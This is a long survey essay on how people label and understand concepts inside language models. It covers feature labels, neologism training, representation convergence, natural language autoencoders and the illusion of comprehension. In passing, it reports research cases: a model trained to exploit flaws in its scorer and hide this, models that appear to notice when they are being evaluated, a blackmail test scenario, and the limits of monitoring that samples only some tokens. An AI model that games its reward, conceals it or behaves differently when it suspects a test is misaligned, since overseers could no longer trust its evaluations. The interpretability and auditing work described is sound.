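A common reply to Goodman is that some categories exist in nature independently of language, and that green is closer to one of these natural kinds than grue is. Quine later gave a reason to expect people to notice natural kinds. In a passage reproduced in Evolving Thoughts' *Evolution Quotes* (2012), he suggests that our sense of which things are similar presumably comes from natural selection, insofar as that sense fits real regularities and helps us predict. Science then refines that sense. A model trained to predict might learn the same regularities. But language models mostly predict what people write, and a feature for "stop" after "don't" can help with that without matching any natural kind.

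Another reply is to prefer the simplest hypothesis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Natural Properties* mentions simplicity of definition as a criterion for how natural a property is. But Goodman's reversal of "green" and "grue" makes this criterion hard to apply, because what counts as simple depends on the words we start with. The same difficulty arises in sparse autoencoders, where the training penalty favored "starts with S, except for 'short'" even though "starts with S" is simpler in English.

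The most practical reply is to keep testing. *Counterfactuals and Grue* notes that everyone accepts Goodman's definitions, but people may still disagree about which properties depend on how we observe things. We can't go back and leave an emerald unexamined, but a researcher can run a model twice on the same sentence with a single change, as Karne did by switching alphabets. Such tests can eliminate any particular rival to a label, though never all of them at once. An auditor has the much smaller job of eliminating the rivals that would lead to a different decision.

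### The case for new words

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people should invent new words instead of trying to make old ones fit. They picture machine and human concepts as overlapping sets, each containing some concepts that the other lacks. They expect even the concepts that seem shared to differ on close inspection.

They assume this difference and illustrate it with games. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in a game that included a move human experts found very surprising. The move may have come from a pattern that people had never noticed. Kim and other researchers had also extracted chess concepts from AlphaZero and taught them to four top grandmasters. The chess example supports the idea that machines can have concepts people lack, but it also shows that people can learn some of them.

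Their example closest to feature labeling is the "sentiment neuron", a unit OpenAI described in 2017 whose activation matched the positive or negative tone of sentences fairly well on a standard dataset. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim accept that "sentiment" is not a bad label, but would rather call the concept sentiment_M, with M for machine. They want researchers to expect differences from human sentiment instead of seeing what they hoped to find, which the familiar name makes more likely. They don't identify any such differences, so the new name is a precaution. They also acknowledge that people can use a new name for a concept without understanding it. An auditor who reads "sentiment_M" will still need a description of what makes the neuron fire.

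They consider the objection that larger models will come to share our concepts without any special effort, since models already have much more in common with people than they did a few years ago. They doubt this for two reasons. First, changing one meaningless word in a prompt can drastically alter a model's answer, and people can't explain why. Second, machines that surpass people will probably do so using concepts people don't have, which would make their concepts less like ours. The second reason is plausible but not conclusive, because a system could also outperform people by applying familiar concepts faster, more consistently or to more information.

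Another objection is that existing words are enough, because we can always write a longer description. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim agree that ordinary language may be able to describe any concept, though perhaps at great length, but they argue that long descriptions are awkward to use and hard to combine. Without the word "house", we would have to explain the idea every time, and we couldn't form "houseboat" or "courthouse". This is a good reason to want new words, but it doesn't support the suggestion in their title that understanding is impossible without them.

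### Training a model to use a new word

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim also taught new words to Google's Gemma. They added a token to its vocabulary and trained only that token's vector. Each training example paired a prompt containing the new word with one preferred and one rejected answer, so the word came to mean whatever made the preferred answers more likely.

One new word stood for keeping to a requested length. On the test prompts, the model never met length requirements of several hundred words without this word, but often did with it. Another new word stood for variety. When Gemma had to guess a number from 1 to 9, it nearly always chose 5 or 7, so even 100 guesses had only about a 20% chance of including the right number, compared with 69% for ten random guesses. The new word made Gemma's guesses much more varied.

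These two words taught the model human ideas, while a third was meant to capture the model's own idea of a good answer. Gemma scored several of its answers to each question, and the researchers trained the word on the best and worst of them. When asked for an "extremely" good answer in this new sense, the model gave answers it scored at 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 when asked for an "extremely not" good one. One of the "not good" answers was a refusal to provide a tiramisu recipe, which fits Gemma's tendency to score refusals low. The difference in scores is small, but it suggests how a new word could reveal a model's standards.

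Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested the method more thoroughly on Gemma 3 4B. They chose seven behaviors and trained a word for each on 2,100 examples. They then asked the model what each word meant, in two ways. In one, the model listed synonyms. In the other, it answered twelve questions about the word, and a stronger model turned the answers into a long description. To check these explanations, the researchers put each one into the prompt in place of the new word and measured how much of the effect remained:

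score = (behavior with the word or description − normal behavior) ÷ (behavior in the training examples − normal behavior)

A score of 100% means that the model behaves as it does in the training examples.

| Behavior | New word | Long description | First synonym | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | −1% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 36% | 58% |
| Single sentences | 98% | 98% | 86% | 86% |
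| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 2% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 17% | 33% |
| Refusals | 95% | 76% | 23% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 13% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 25% | 39% |

The single synonyms did badly, which supports the worry about short labels. But the synonyms came from the model, and some were poor. For flattery it gave "unmatched" and "unrivaled", where a person would have said "flattering". The 25% average therefore doesn't measure how well the best English word would do.

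The long descriptions did nearly as well as the new words overall, and slightly better, 92% to 90% on average, when one behavior, frequent use of "like", is left out. That behavior is not hard to describe in English, but the researchers suspect that the stronger model saw Gemma using "like" often in its answers and copied the habit without describing it.

Plain instructions also did well in a separate test. In *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025) trained two new words for the model Mistral 7B. For short answers, the new word scored 95.5% and an ordinary instruction scored 94.8%. For answers suited to children, the instruction did better, scoring 85.7% against 69.2% for the new word. The instructions had an advantage because they were the same ones used to generate the training examples.

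All of these behaviors began as ideas that people could already state in English. The closest to an exception is "likely", a word that Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues used for answers to which Google's Gemini assigns a higher probability than to a reference answer. Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time with the trained word and 28% of the time when the prompt contained five examples instead. For short answers, the examples worked better, at 92% against 74%. The new word was therefore most useful for the concept furthest from everyday speech, though the researchers didn't compare it with a written description.

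The experiments also showed that a model can use an ordinary word in an unfamiliar way. When asked for synonyms of the word for single-sentence answers, Gemma gave "lack". Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut the average length of its answers from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median length of Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers from 37 sentences to 4. The researchers call such words machine-only synonyms. They could matter for auto-interpretation because the model that writes a label and the model that scores it might use it in the same way while a human reader takes it to mean something else, although nobody has shown this happening with feature labels.

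Later methods train new words differently. *Concept Tokens* (2026) replaces each mention of a concept in a set of ordinary definitions with a new token, then trains the token's vector so that the model predicts the surrounding text. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) also lets the model write the new word, which the earlier method of Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues did not allow. In each method, researchers create a word from examples or definitions they chose. None of these methods starts with a feature already inside the model and shows that ordinary language can't describe it.

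### Evidence that models and people share concepts

The strongest objection to the argument is that the structure of the world may make some concepts more useful than others. John Wentworth's *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* divides this idea into three claims. The first is that, for most physical systems, a short summary contains all the information that is relevant far from the system. The second is that these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday life, and the third is that many different kinds of mind will learn roughly the same ones. For example, a gear contains a huge number of moving atoms, but someone can predict the rest of the gearbox from the gear's angle alone. A model that learned to predict gearboxes would probably represent the angle too, and "angle" would then be the right label.

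In the discussion of *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth argues that no natural concept has others arbitrarily close to it, so a few examples are enough to identify the intended one. This bears directly on Goodman's problem, and it would explain how people learn what "snow" means from a handful of cases. On this view, not every mind will have every concept, since people on a tropical island may never need one for snow, but any two minds that have a given concept will mean the same thing by it.

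Commenters objected that languages, cultures and academic fields divide the world differently even though human brains are very similar. For example, Western anthropologists struggled to understand traditional Polynesian navigators, who track their progress against a reference island that may be imaginary. Another commenter expected "tree" to be a more natural concept than "justice", which depends on human instincts and history. If so, labels for physical things should be more reliable than labels such as "deception". Wentworth presented the hypothesis as something to test, and said the necessary tools didn't yet exist. *Natural Abstractions*, a later review, formalizes proofs of several of his theoretical results but criticizes the program's progress.

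Comparing trained models gives more direct evidence. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that models become more alike as they improve, even when one learns from text and another from images. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming" and extends this to similarities with the human brain, though it finds no agreement on what the models are converging toward. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) uses the hypothesis to predict that larger models should match brain recordings better if brains share the same representation.

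How much models converge depends on how researchers measure it. One measure counts how many of each input's nearest neighbors two models share. Another, centered kernel alignment (CKA), compares the similarities among all the inputs at once. Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that larger models can score higher on such measures for purely statistical reasons. According to the summary in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), they corrected for this by comparing each score with scores from shuffled data. The trend toward greater overall similarity then largely disappeared, but the trend toward more shared neighbors remained.

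The overall trend may still be real, and Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) consider the question open. They show in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the correction can itself remove the trend when researchers apply it to the best-matching pair of layers.

Some of the similarity also doesn't come from learning. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), which studied language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, untrained models had an average CKA of 0.864 and trained ones 0.612, so training made the models less alike by this measure. The remaining similarity was concentrated in the layers that process the input, before the model produces an answer. Since CKA is one of the measures that need correcting, the exact figures are somewhat uncertain.

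Agreement about neighbors supports approximate labels. If models consistently place "tangerine" near "orange", they are probably picking up a similarity that people also see. But a feature label also implies a boundary between what the feature covers and what it doesn't. In the invented example, one model could have a feature for citrus and another a feature for things people peel, and both could still place "tangerine" next to "orange". *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) notes that two models can match on one set of inputs and differ on others, which is Goodman's problem again. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) warns that without an account of what determines a representation's content, researchers may mistake chance correlations for shared concepts.

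Most of these comparisons use models trained on material people produced, so the models may agree because of their data rather than because the world has only one sensible set of categories. That would weaken the hypothesis but not the case for human labels, because a model that has to predict an English caption for a picture benefits from learning the distinctions English speakers make. Human words should then fit best where people write often and consistently about a subject, and worse for the model's internal bookkeeping, which nobody writes about.

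### What long descriptions can and can't do

Even if a model has unfamiliar concepts, people can describe many new things with old words. A vocabulary of 1,000 words provides 1,000 one-word labels but allows 1,000⁵, or a million billion, five-word sequences. Most are nonsense, but the rest still far outnumber the single words. For example, "things people peel or unwrap" describes a category with five familiar words. Researchers can also have a model generate whole sentences from its activations instead of choosing a short label.

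We can describe how a feature behaves on twenty items by listing the ones it fires on. This works for any of the 2²⁰ possible combinations, about a million, but the list doesn't help us predict whether the feature will fire on a new item. A useful description has to be short enough to state a pattern and precise enough to predict new cases. A feature with many unrelated exceptions may have no such description.

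A correct description can also be hard to use. The "likely" concept has a definition in ordinary English, "an answer that Gemini considers more probable than the reference answer", but a person who understood it would have trouble picking out such answers without running Gemini.

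## Descriptions in whole sentences instead of short labels

A short label has to cover every input on which a feature fires. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes one activation vector at a time, so it can use several sentences to describe what a model represents at one token of one text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced the method at Anthropic in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. An auditor who uses an NLA doesn't have to search a feature dictionary for a "deception" feature that it may not contain, but does have to decide how much of the NLA's description to believe.

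### From activation to text and back

An NLA consists of two copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives a fixed prompt to describe a vector. The activation vector takes the place of a word's vector in that prompt, and the verbalizer writes four or five short passages about it. The second copy, the reconstructor, keeps only the layers up to the one the vector came from. It estimates the original vector from those passages alone.

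Training reduces the squared distance between the original vector h and the reconstruction ĥ. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement: it writes descriptions, and training makes those that lead to a smaller error more likely. The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) ÷ (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

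Here h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that ignored the text and always guessed h̄ would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The NLAs for three Claude models scored 0.6 to 0.8. A score of 0.7 means the squared error is 30% of what guessing the average would give. The score measures how much of the vector can be recovered from the English text, not what share of the text's sentences are true.

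### What keeps the text readable

The training objective doesn't require English, so the two copies could develop a private code. In some runs of early experiments, the text gradually became garbled while the FVE kept rising.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prevented this in two ways. First, they gave the training a warm start. They cut passages of text off at random points and had Claude Opus 4.5 write down what a language model would be "thinking about" there. They then trained the verbalizer to produce these summaries from the activation at the last token, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the summary. The warm start alone gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. Second, during the reinforcement stage, they penalized the verbalizer for drifting from the writing style it had after the warm start.

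The researchers checked the descriptions for a hidden code by paraphrasing them, shuffling their passages and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so the reconstructor seems to rely mostly on the ordinary meaning of the words.

Neither measure ensures that the text is true. Claude wrote the warm-start summaries from the passages, without seeing any activations, so the verbalizer begins by learning to write plausible guesses about a model's thinking. The verbalizer also has to approximate any concept that English has no word for, though whole sentences give it more room to do so than a short label would. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues add that some information may not be expressible in words at all, such as the trigger for a backdoor implanted in a model.

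### What the descriptions have helped researchers find

An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. NLA descriptions mentioned Russian long before the model wrote any, and before any obvious cue in the prompt. This led the researchers to suspect that someone had translated prompts in the training data into English but left the answers in the original language. They then found such data. The descriptions had led them to a guess about something outside the model, and that guess could easily have been wrong.

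The researchers also used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that others had trained to exploit flaws in the system that scores its answers, and to hide this. AI agents with an NLA could find this root cause without access to the training data, while agents with SAE features could not do so reliably. The results depended on the layer, and descriptions from an NLA trained on a later layer often mentioned particular quirks of the model but not the scoring system behind them.

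An NLA can also bring out information that a model fails to report when asked. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, asked the open model Qwen3-8B for the age group of a blog's author, the period of a book, and the native language of an essay's writer. With almost all of the 32 question wordings they tried, the model was more accurate when it read NLA descriptions of four to eight of its own activations than when it read the text itself. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, did much better from the text alone, so this test gives little evidence about what NLAs add for the most capable models.

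### Changing "rabbit" to "mouse"

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether editing a description changes what the model does. They gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". The NLA description at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. They edited this description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They then used the reconstructor to turn the original and edited descriptions into vectors, and added the difference to the model's activation at the line break.

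When the intervention was strong enough, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit" and ended it with "mouse" or "house" about half the time. Some of the other attempts were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the activation outright with the vector for the edited text had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it worked on Haiku 3.5 at a different layer.

The researchers acknowledge that the edit may simply have made the word "mouse" more likely. A second experiment avoids this problem. The prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions of one token in the formula, then steered the model with the difference. Odd answers became more common than with a random vector, and making the word "penalty"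 more likely wouldn't explain that. But the model's behavior on this prompt was brittle, and the researchers could not reproduce the setup through Anthropic's public service.

### False claims in useful descriptions

NLA descriptions often contain false statements about the text the model has read. When a model reads a passage about a historical dynasty, for instance, the description may name a king the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's theme were more often right than claims about details, and that claims repeated at neighboring tokens were more often right than claims that appeared once. They recommend reading the descriptions for themes and confirming anything important by another method.

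*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) measured the problem in four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. One judge model saw only the description. It answered questions about the original text, such as its topic or tense, and picked the text's true continuation from ten candidates. Another judge compared each claim in the description with the original text.

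| Model described | Questions about the text answered correctly | Continuation picked correctly | Claims the text contradicts or doesn't support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 79.4% | 98.0% | 92.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 84.7% | 96.6% | 83.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85.7% | 98.2% | 76.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.7% | 99.0% | 76.4% |

The last column doesn't measure how often descriptions are false, because a claim can be true of the model without any support in the preceding text. For example, a description might correctly say that the model is about to write "rabbit" when nothing in the text suggests it. Still, many of the errors are obvious. One text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, and the description gave the name as "Kristopher Ellis", then "Scott Gellell", then "Tracy Ellzell". The wrong surnames look and sound a little like the right one, so they may well have helped the reconstructor.

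Anthropic's researchers expected training to reduce false claims, but the rate stayed roughly flat. When Lek and colleagues trained their own NLAs on three open models, unsupported claims and writing defects increased as reconstruction improved. The two groups used different models and judges, which could explain the different results, but neither found that better reconstruction made the descriptions more accurate.

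Bazzani and Mossing tried rewarding claims that a judge model could verify against the text and penalizing those it could disprove. Doing this only for the last 50 training steps made the checkable claims substantially more accurate, but doing it throughout training made the descriptions vague and full of hedges.

Lek and colleagues changed the reconstruction task instead, because the usual error can fail to reward true information. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right, and the description narrows this to "left or right". The average of those two directions is zero, so the reconstructor's best single guess is no better than before. Their method, Flow-NLA, also gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation to denoise. Now "left or right" helps, because it rules out two directions that the noisy copy may leave possible. In three models, the descriptions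 stayed useful while unsupported claims grew more slowly. But the reward still depends on predicting the activation, and Lek and colleagues accept that it may continue to favor unsupported wording.

### Identifying an activation without describing its role

False statements about a text are easy to check because the auditor has the text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) are more concerned with statements about what an activation does. They argue that good reconstruction shows only that a description contains enough information to pick out the activation. The description could still be wrong about what the activation does.

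The main example is a description with two parts. The first lists words that activate the state, such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the second claims that the model has decided to break bad news gently. The first part may be all the reconstructor needs. If so, deleting the second part, or replacing it with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would not change the vector. If the second part does change the vector, training rewards it for moving the reconstruction closer to the original, whether or not the claim is true.

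Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had some evidence that the reconstructor is sensitive to truth. They deleted single claims from descriptions and found that removing true claims worsened reconstruction more than removing false ones. But removing false claims related to the text also worsened it more than removing unrelated false claims. Šekrst and Geld reply that a reconstructor responding to how close a claim is to the text's content would produce the same order, since true claims are usually the closest. Both trends were noisy, and all the deleted claims were about the text, so the experiment didn't test claims about the model's reasoning.

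*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives a reason to expect this. Two descriptions that differ in one claim have almost the same wording, so a reconstructor for which small changes in text produce small changes in output will turn them into almost the same vector, whichever claim is true. This conjecture is backed by experiments on a single natural language autoencoder, and the paper treats its strongest version as probably false, because truth and reconstruction could happen to be correlated.

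The editing experiments are the best evidence against the objection. Šekrst and Geld accept that replacing "reward" with "penalty" changed the reconstruction and then the model's behavior. In their view, the new word selected a different region of the activation space, and the steering, rather than the reconstruction score, showed what that region does. They also note that the model may have responded to the edit as it would to a prompt stating that even numbers are penalized. That would connect the state to the choice without showing that the state is a belief.

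They are right about the score, but identifying and describing overlap more than their example suggests. A model that is about to write "rabbit" probably has somewhat different activations from one that has merely read about a rabbit. If so, the claim that the line will end with "rabbit" helps to identify the activation because it describes its role, and training can reward the claim for that. This isn't guaranteed for any particular claim, and it seems least likely for claims about motives, such as softening bad news, where a false motive could go with much the same words.

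### Evaluation awareness and the limits of checking

The distinction matters most for claims that a model believes it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took descriptions at 50 random tokens from each transcript and flagged the transcript if any description referred to an evaluation. In 10 of 16 evaluations, they flagged more than 5% of transcripts, and in seven of those ten the model never mentioned being tested. They also flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both of which were about designing evaluations. Steering the model toward or away from awareness of testing moved the share of flagged transcripts in the expected direction. Making the prompts more realistic lowered that share or left it unchanged.

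Šekrst and Geld object that a state which tracks artificial-looking prompts, or the format of a benchmark, would respond the same way. The results show that something in the model tracks the difference between tests and real use, but not whether "the model believes this is a test" is the right description. To check whether a model behaves well only when it suspects it is being tested, an auditor would have to change that state and see whether the behavior changes too.

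Šekrst and Geld point out that Anthropic's advice to confirm descriptions by other methods is hardest to follow for hidden goals and deception, because nobody has an independent record of a production model's goals. Their proposal partly addresses this problem. The auditor edits only the claim about the activation's role and checks whether the reconstruction changes. If it doesn't, the score doesn't support the claim. If it does, the auditor steers the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and compares its behavior with what the claim predicts. In the couplet, for example, one edit could mention a mouse somewhere in the poem, while another could state that the line will end with "mouse". If both had the same effect, the claim about planning would have added nothing.

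*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) also treats the two questions separately. Its audit of 1,517 claims from an NLA for Qwen 2.5 7B counts a claim as faithful if it is true of the activation and grounded in it, whether or not it describes what the model computes next.

Bazzani and Mossing tested whether NLA descriptions could help a judge identify the cause of a model's error. They showed Qwen3-8B a series of 30 multiple-choice questions with the correct option marked, then one with a wrong option marked. When the model got the last question wrong, a judge read the NLA description at the mark and decided whether the mark had caused the error. They checked the judge's decision by removing the mark and asking the question again. Scores on this test rose during the first 100 training steps and then stopped improving, and changes to the method that helped on most other tests didn't help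 on this one. They also cite a finding by Karvonen and colleagues that several tools for reading activations, including NLAs, were no better than the transcript alone for predicting whether an edit to the prompt would change a model's behavior.

Šekrst and Geld would expect reconstruction to be a poor guide to this kind of claim. But Bazzani and Mossing suggest another explanation, that a single activation may carry little information about what the model would have done under a different prompt. In that case, even a truthful description of the activation could not supply that information.

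### Describing a feature from its vector

NLAs describe whole activations, so they don't replace the labels on an SAE's features. *SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to single features. The method adds a feature's decoder direction to a model's activations while the model processes a fixed prompt, and the model generates a description of the feature. The labeler uses no activating examples, so labeling a new dictionary doesn't require searching a large collection of text.

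The model learns this skill from labels. Meng and colleagues took Neuronpedia labels for Gemma 3 features and used a language model to filter out the vague and poorly supported ones. They then trained the upper layers of a Gemma model to produce the remaining labels from the features' directions. To test it, they gave it features it had not seen, and another model judged whether each new description agreed with the Neuronpedia label.

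The best version, trained on 48,000 labels for layer 16 of the 27-billion-parameter model, agreed with 52.3% of labels that had passed the training filter. With a stricter filter, agreement was 56.1% for features from the whole dictionary and 80.5% for a group of low-numbered features, which the autoencoder's training prioritizes. Without training on the labels, the same model agreed with at most 2.5%. The vectors therefore carry much of the information in the labels, at least at layer 16. At layer 53, agreement on the two larger test sets was only about 25%.

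Meng and colleagues stress that agreement with Neuronpedia doesn't establish that a description is correct, because Neuronpedia's labels come from top-activating examples. In some hand-picked cases where the two disagree, SAEVerbalizer's description fits the feature better. Neuronpedia labeled one feature "lasting, enduring, eternal states", while SAEVerbalizer produced "forever", and the token that activated the feature most was "forever" every time.

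Training on existing labels also limits what SAEVerbalizer can correct. A feature's decoder direction relates to its effects, but the training labels describe its inputs, so SAEVerbalizer learns to predict what a labeler would have written after reading the feature's strongest examples. Because it receives nothing from the encoder, it cannot directly detect that a "mice" feature does not activate on Cyrillic sentences about mice.

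### How far Anthropic relies on these tools

Anthropic publicly announced the method in *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), subtitled "Turning Claude's thoughts into text". Šekrst and Geld complain that the subtitle encourages regulators and other readers to treat the descriptions as testimony. In its audits, Anthropic has used the descriptions more as leads. According to Bazzani and Mossing, researchers auditing Claude Opus 4.8 used the method to find cases where the model appeared to reason about a grader, although neither the prompt nor the model's answer mentioned grading.

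By the end of 2026, the company's interpretability team had made it a priority to monitor models for misbehavior that the models don't put into words. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team has shifted from its long-term aim of fully understanding a network's mechanisms to work that can help with safety within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can do more reasoning without writing it down, so reading their output may catch fewer problems. Lindsey therefore considers it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy methods that inspect a model's activations directly.

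The computation NLAs require limits their use in such monitoring. An NLA writes about 500 tokens for every activation, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found it impractical to cover transcripts of more than about ten thousand tokens in full. Sampling only a few tokens can miss important information. In a test where Opus 4.6 could blackmail an engineer, the model sometimes wrote openly that it suspected an evaluation. The NLA measure detected this suspicion less often than a plain reading of the transcript did, and even the descriptions of tokens right next to the model's statement did not mention it.

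## How a name comes to be taken for understanding

Two people can read the same feature label and differ in how much they think it tells them. For example, "starts with S" is a fairly good label for the Gemma feature that detects words starting with S but doesn't fire on "short". Someone who is certain that the feature will fire on "short" has overrated the label, while someone who expects a few exceptions has not. Readers can also recognize when a label tells them little. Someone who sees a feature named "con" and suspects that the labeling model just picked out part of "non-consecutively" knows little about the feature but is aware of that.

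People have an illusion of comprehension when they are more confident that they understand a feature than their ability to predict its behavior justifies. They are mistaken about their own knowledge, so scores that measure the label can't detect the illusion. If people who use a label predict correctly on 74% of texts, we still don't know whether they expected to get 74% or 99% right.

### Measuring overconfidence in a label

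Researchers could measure the illusion by giving people a label and a set of held-out texts. For each text, the reader predicts whether the feature fires and states how likely the prediction is to be right, from 50% for a guess to 100% for certainty. Then

overconfidence = average stated confidence − share of correct predictions

A group that is 90% confident on average and gets 13 of 20 texts right (65%) is overconfident by 25 percentage points.

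The label may not be the cause, because people might be just as overconfident after reading the feature's examples without it, so a second group should see the same examples with only the feature's number. Suppose this group is 70% confident and 62% accurate, while the group with the label is 88% confident and 66% accurate. The label is informative, since it raised accuracy by 4 points, but it also raised confidence by 18 points, increasing overconfidence from 8 points to 22.

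The choice of texts also affects the result. Random texts would be too easy, as they are in detection tests. But if every text were as tricky as "coffin" is for a "coffee" feature, almost anyone would look overconfident. A fair test would include both kinds of text and report the results for each separately.

Several studies have carried out parts of this test. In *C2R* (2026), which proposes a new way to train autoencoders, three people each made 450 predictions about the activity of 30 features from Gemma 2 2B. This was done to check whether GPT-5-mini could replace people as a judge, and its predictions matched theirs 97.3% of the time. But a person and a model can misread a label in the same way, and the comparison leaves out how sure the people were.

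Studies of image models have used similar designs. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes experiments in which people studied explanations of a classifier's decisions on five images, then predicted its output on seven new ones. In *Disentangling Hallucinations*, Bilgiç et al. (2026) had 200 people identify objects from explanations and rate their confidence and trust. They report that a new explanation method improved both accuracy and confidence. Even when both improve, confidence can rise by more than the gain in accuracy justifies.

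People who explore SAE features directly have trouble checking their understanding of them. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) describes a tool for examining a model that sorts news articles into four topics. Five PhD students, all familiar with SAEs, spent 30 minutes exploring a dictionary of 6,144 features. They interpreted features from example snippets and could type in their own text to see whether a feature fired.

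Some students found the snippets too short to show what a feature represented. Copying a snippet into the test box could produce different activations, because the original activations had also depended on the rest of the article. Some students doubted the quality of the autoencoder, partly because they couldn't reproduce the features' behavior. Kerrigan and colleagues conclude that users need better ways to check their understanding of a feature. The five usability interviews suggest that a chance to test one's guesses helps reduce overconfidence, but they can't show how common overconfidence is.

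None of these studies compared people's confidence in a feature label with how well they could predict the feature. The illusion of comprehension for feature labels is therefore inferred from psychological research on other topics, and nobody has yet measured its size.

### Explanations that include a name

In a 1673 play by Molière, a student doctor explains that opium makes people sleep because it contains a "dormitive virtue", and the examiners applaud. His answer seems only to name opium's effect. *The explanatory effect of a label* (Giffin, Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo, 2017) tested whether such a name makes an explanation more satisfying.

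In three experiments, each with 160 adults in the United States, each participant read one of four stories about odd behavior. In one story, a man called Randy takes an expensive painting from his office after a co-worker jokingly tells him to. Half the participants read that Randy did this because he has a tendency to imitate others and obey commands. The other half read the same explanation with an invented name for the tendency, "Depathapy". Everyone rated the explanation from 1 (not at all satisfying) to 7 (very satisfying). The later experiments changed how the explanation described the tendency.

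| Randy has ... | With the name | Without the name |
|---|---|---|
| a tendency | 4.40 | 3.40 |
| a condition defined by a tendency | 4.39 | 3.58 |
| a condition that causes a tendency | 4.08 | 3.74 |

The name made a significant difference with the first two wordings but not with the third. Giffin and colleagues conclude that people take a name as a sign of an underlying cause, so the name adds nothing when the explanation already states that such a cause exists.

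The 3.74 in the published table is probably a misprint. Giffin and colleagues report that the unnamed explanation scored significantly higher when it mentioned a cause, with a t statistic of 2.60. With 80 people in each group and standard deviations of about 1.85, that requires a gap of about 0.76 points, which would put the score near 4.34. The correction helps their argument, because 4.34 would mean that the effect of the name had disappeared, while at 3.74 it might only have shrunk.

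Another of their results is closer to the illusion of comprehension. In the first experiment, people who saw the name had no more information than those who didn't, but they thought it more likely that someone else with Depathapy would behave as Randy did (5.31 against 4.29). They also rated the condition as less familiar, so the name probably didn't remind them of something they already knew. Since Depathapy doesn't exist, nobody can say which group's expectations were more accurate.

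*The Explanatory Effect of a Label* (2022), a replication with 314 Russian participants, again found that the name made explanations more satisfying and led people to generalize more. But people who saw the name were no more likely to believe in a common cause, which weakens the original account. The paper proposes instead that people use the name to identify what kind of thing they are reading about. On this account, they recognize Depathapy as an illness and apply what they already know about illnesses.

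A follow-up tested 133 students a week after they had read the stories. Those who had seen the name still expected the behavior to generalize to other people. The advantage in satisfaction was no longer significant, but the follow-up had too few participants to show whether it had faded. Many students had forgotten the word "Depathapy" and wrote "disease" or "kleptomania" instead.

If the replication's account is right, readers could assume much more from a label such as "deception" than the evidence for it supports. In people, deception involves an intention, a victim and something to hide. A reader who applies this whole concept to a feature that responds only to deception as a topic will expect the feature to be active when the model lies, and the model to become honest when the feature is turned down.

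Familiar words may add to the effect. In *Explaining without Information*, Hemmatian and Sloman found that people judged explanations worse when their community did not commonly use the label, even if they believed a group of experts had coined it. This happened whether or not the explanation was informative. Most feature labels are everyday words, so they would benefit from being familiar, unlike a feature number or a newly invented term.

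These results may not apply directly to feature labels. "Depathapy" carried no information, whereas a label like "coffee" usually conveys something true about a feature's inputs. The participants also judged explanations of human behavior, and Giffin and colleagues caution that the effect may not extend to categories that don't suggest a hidden cause, such as mathematical ones. The experiments are therefore more relevant to labels like "tactical deception" and "roleplay" than to "citation numbers."

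### The illusion of explanatory depth

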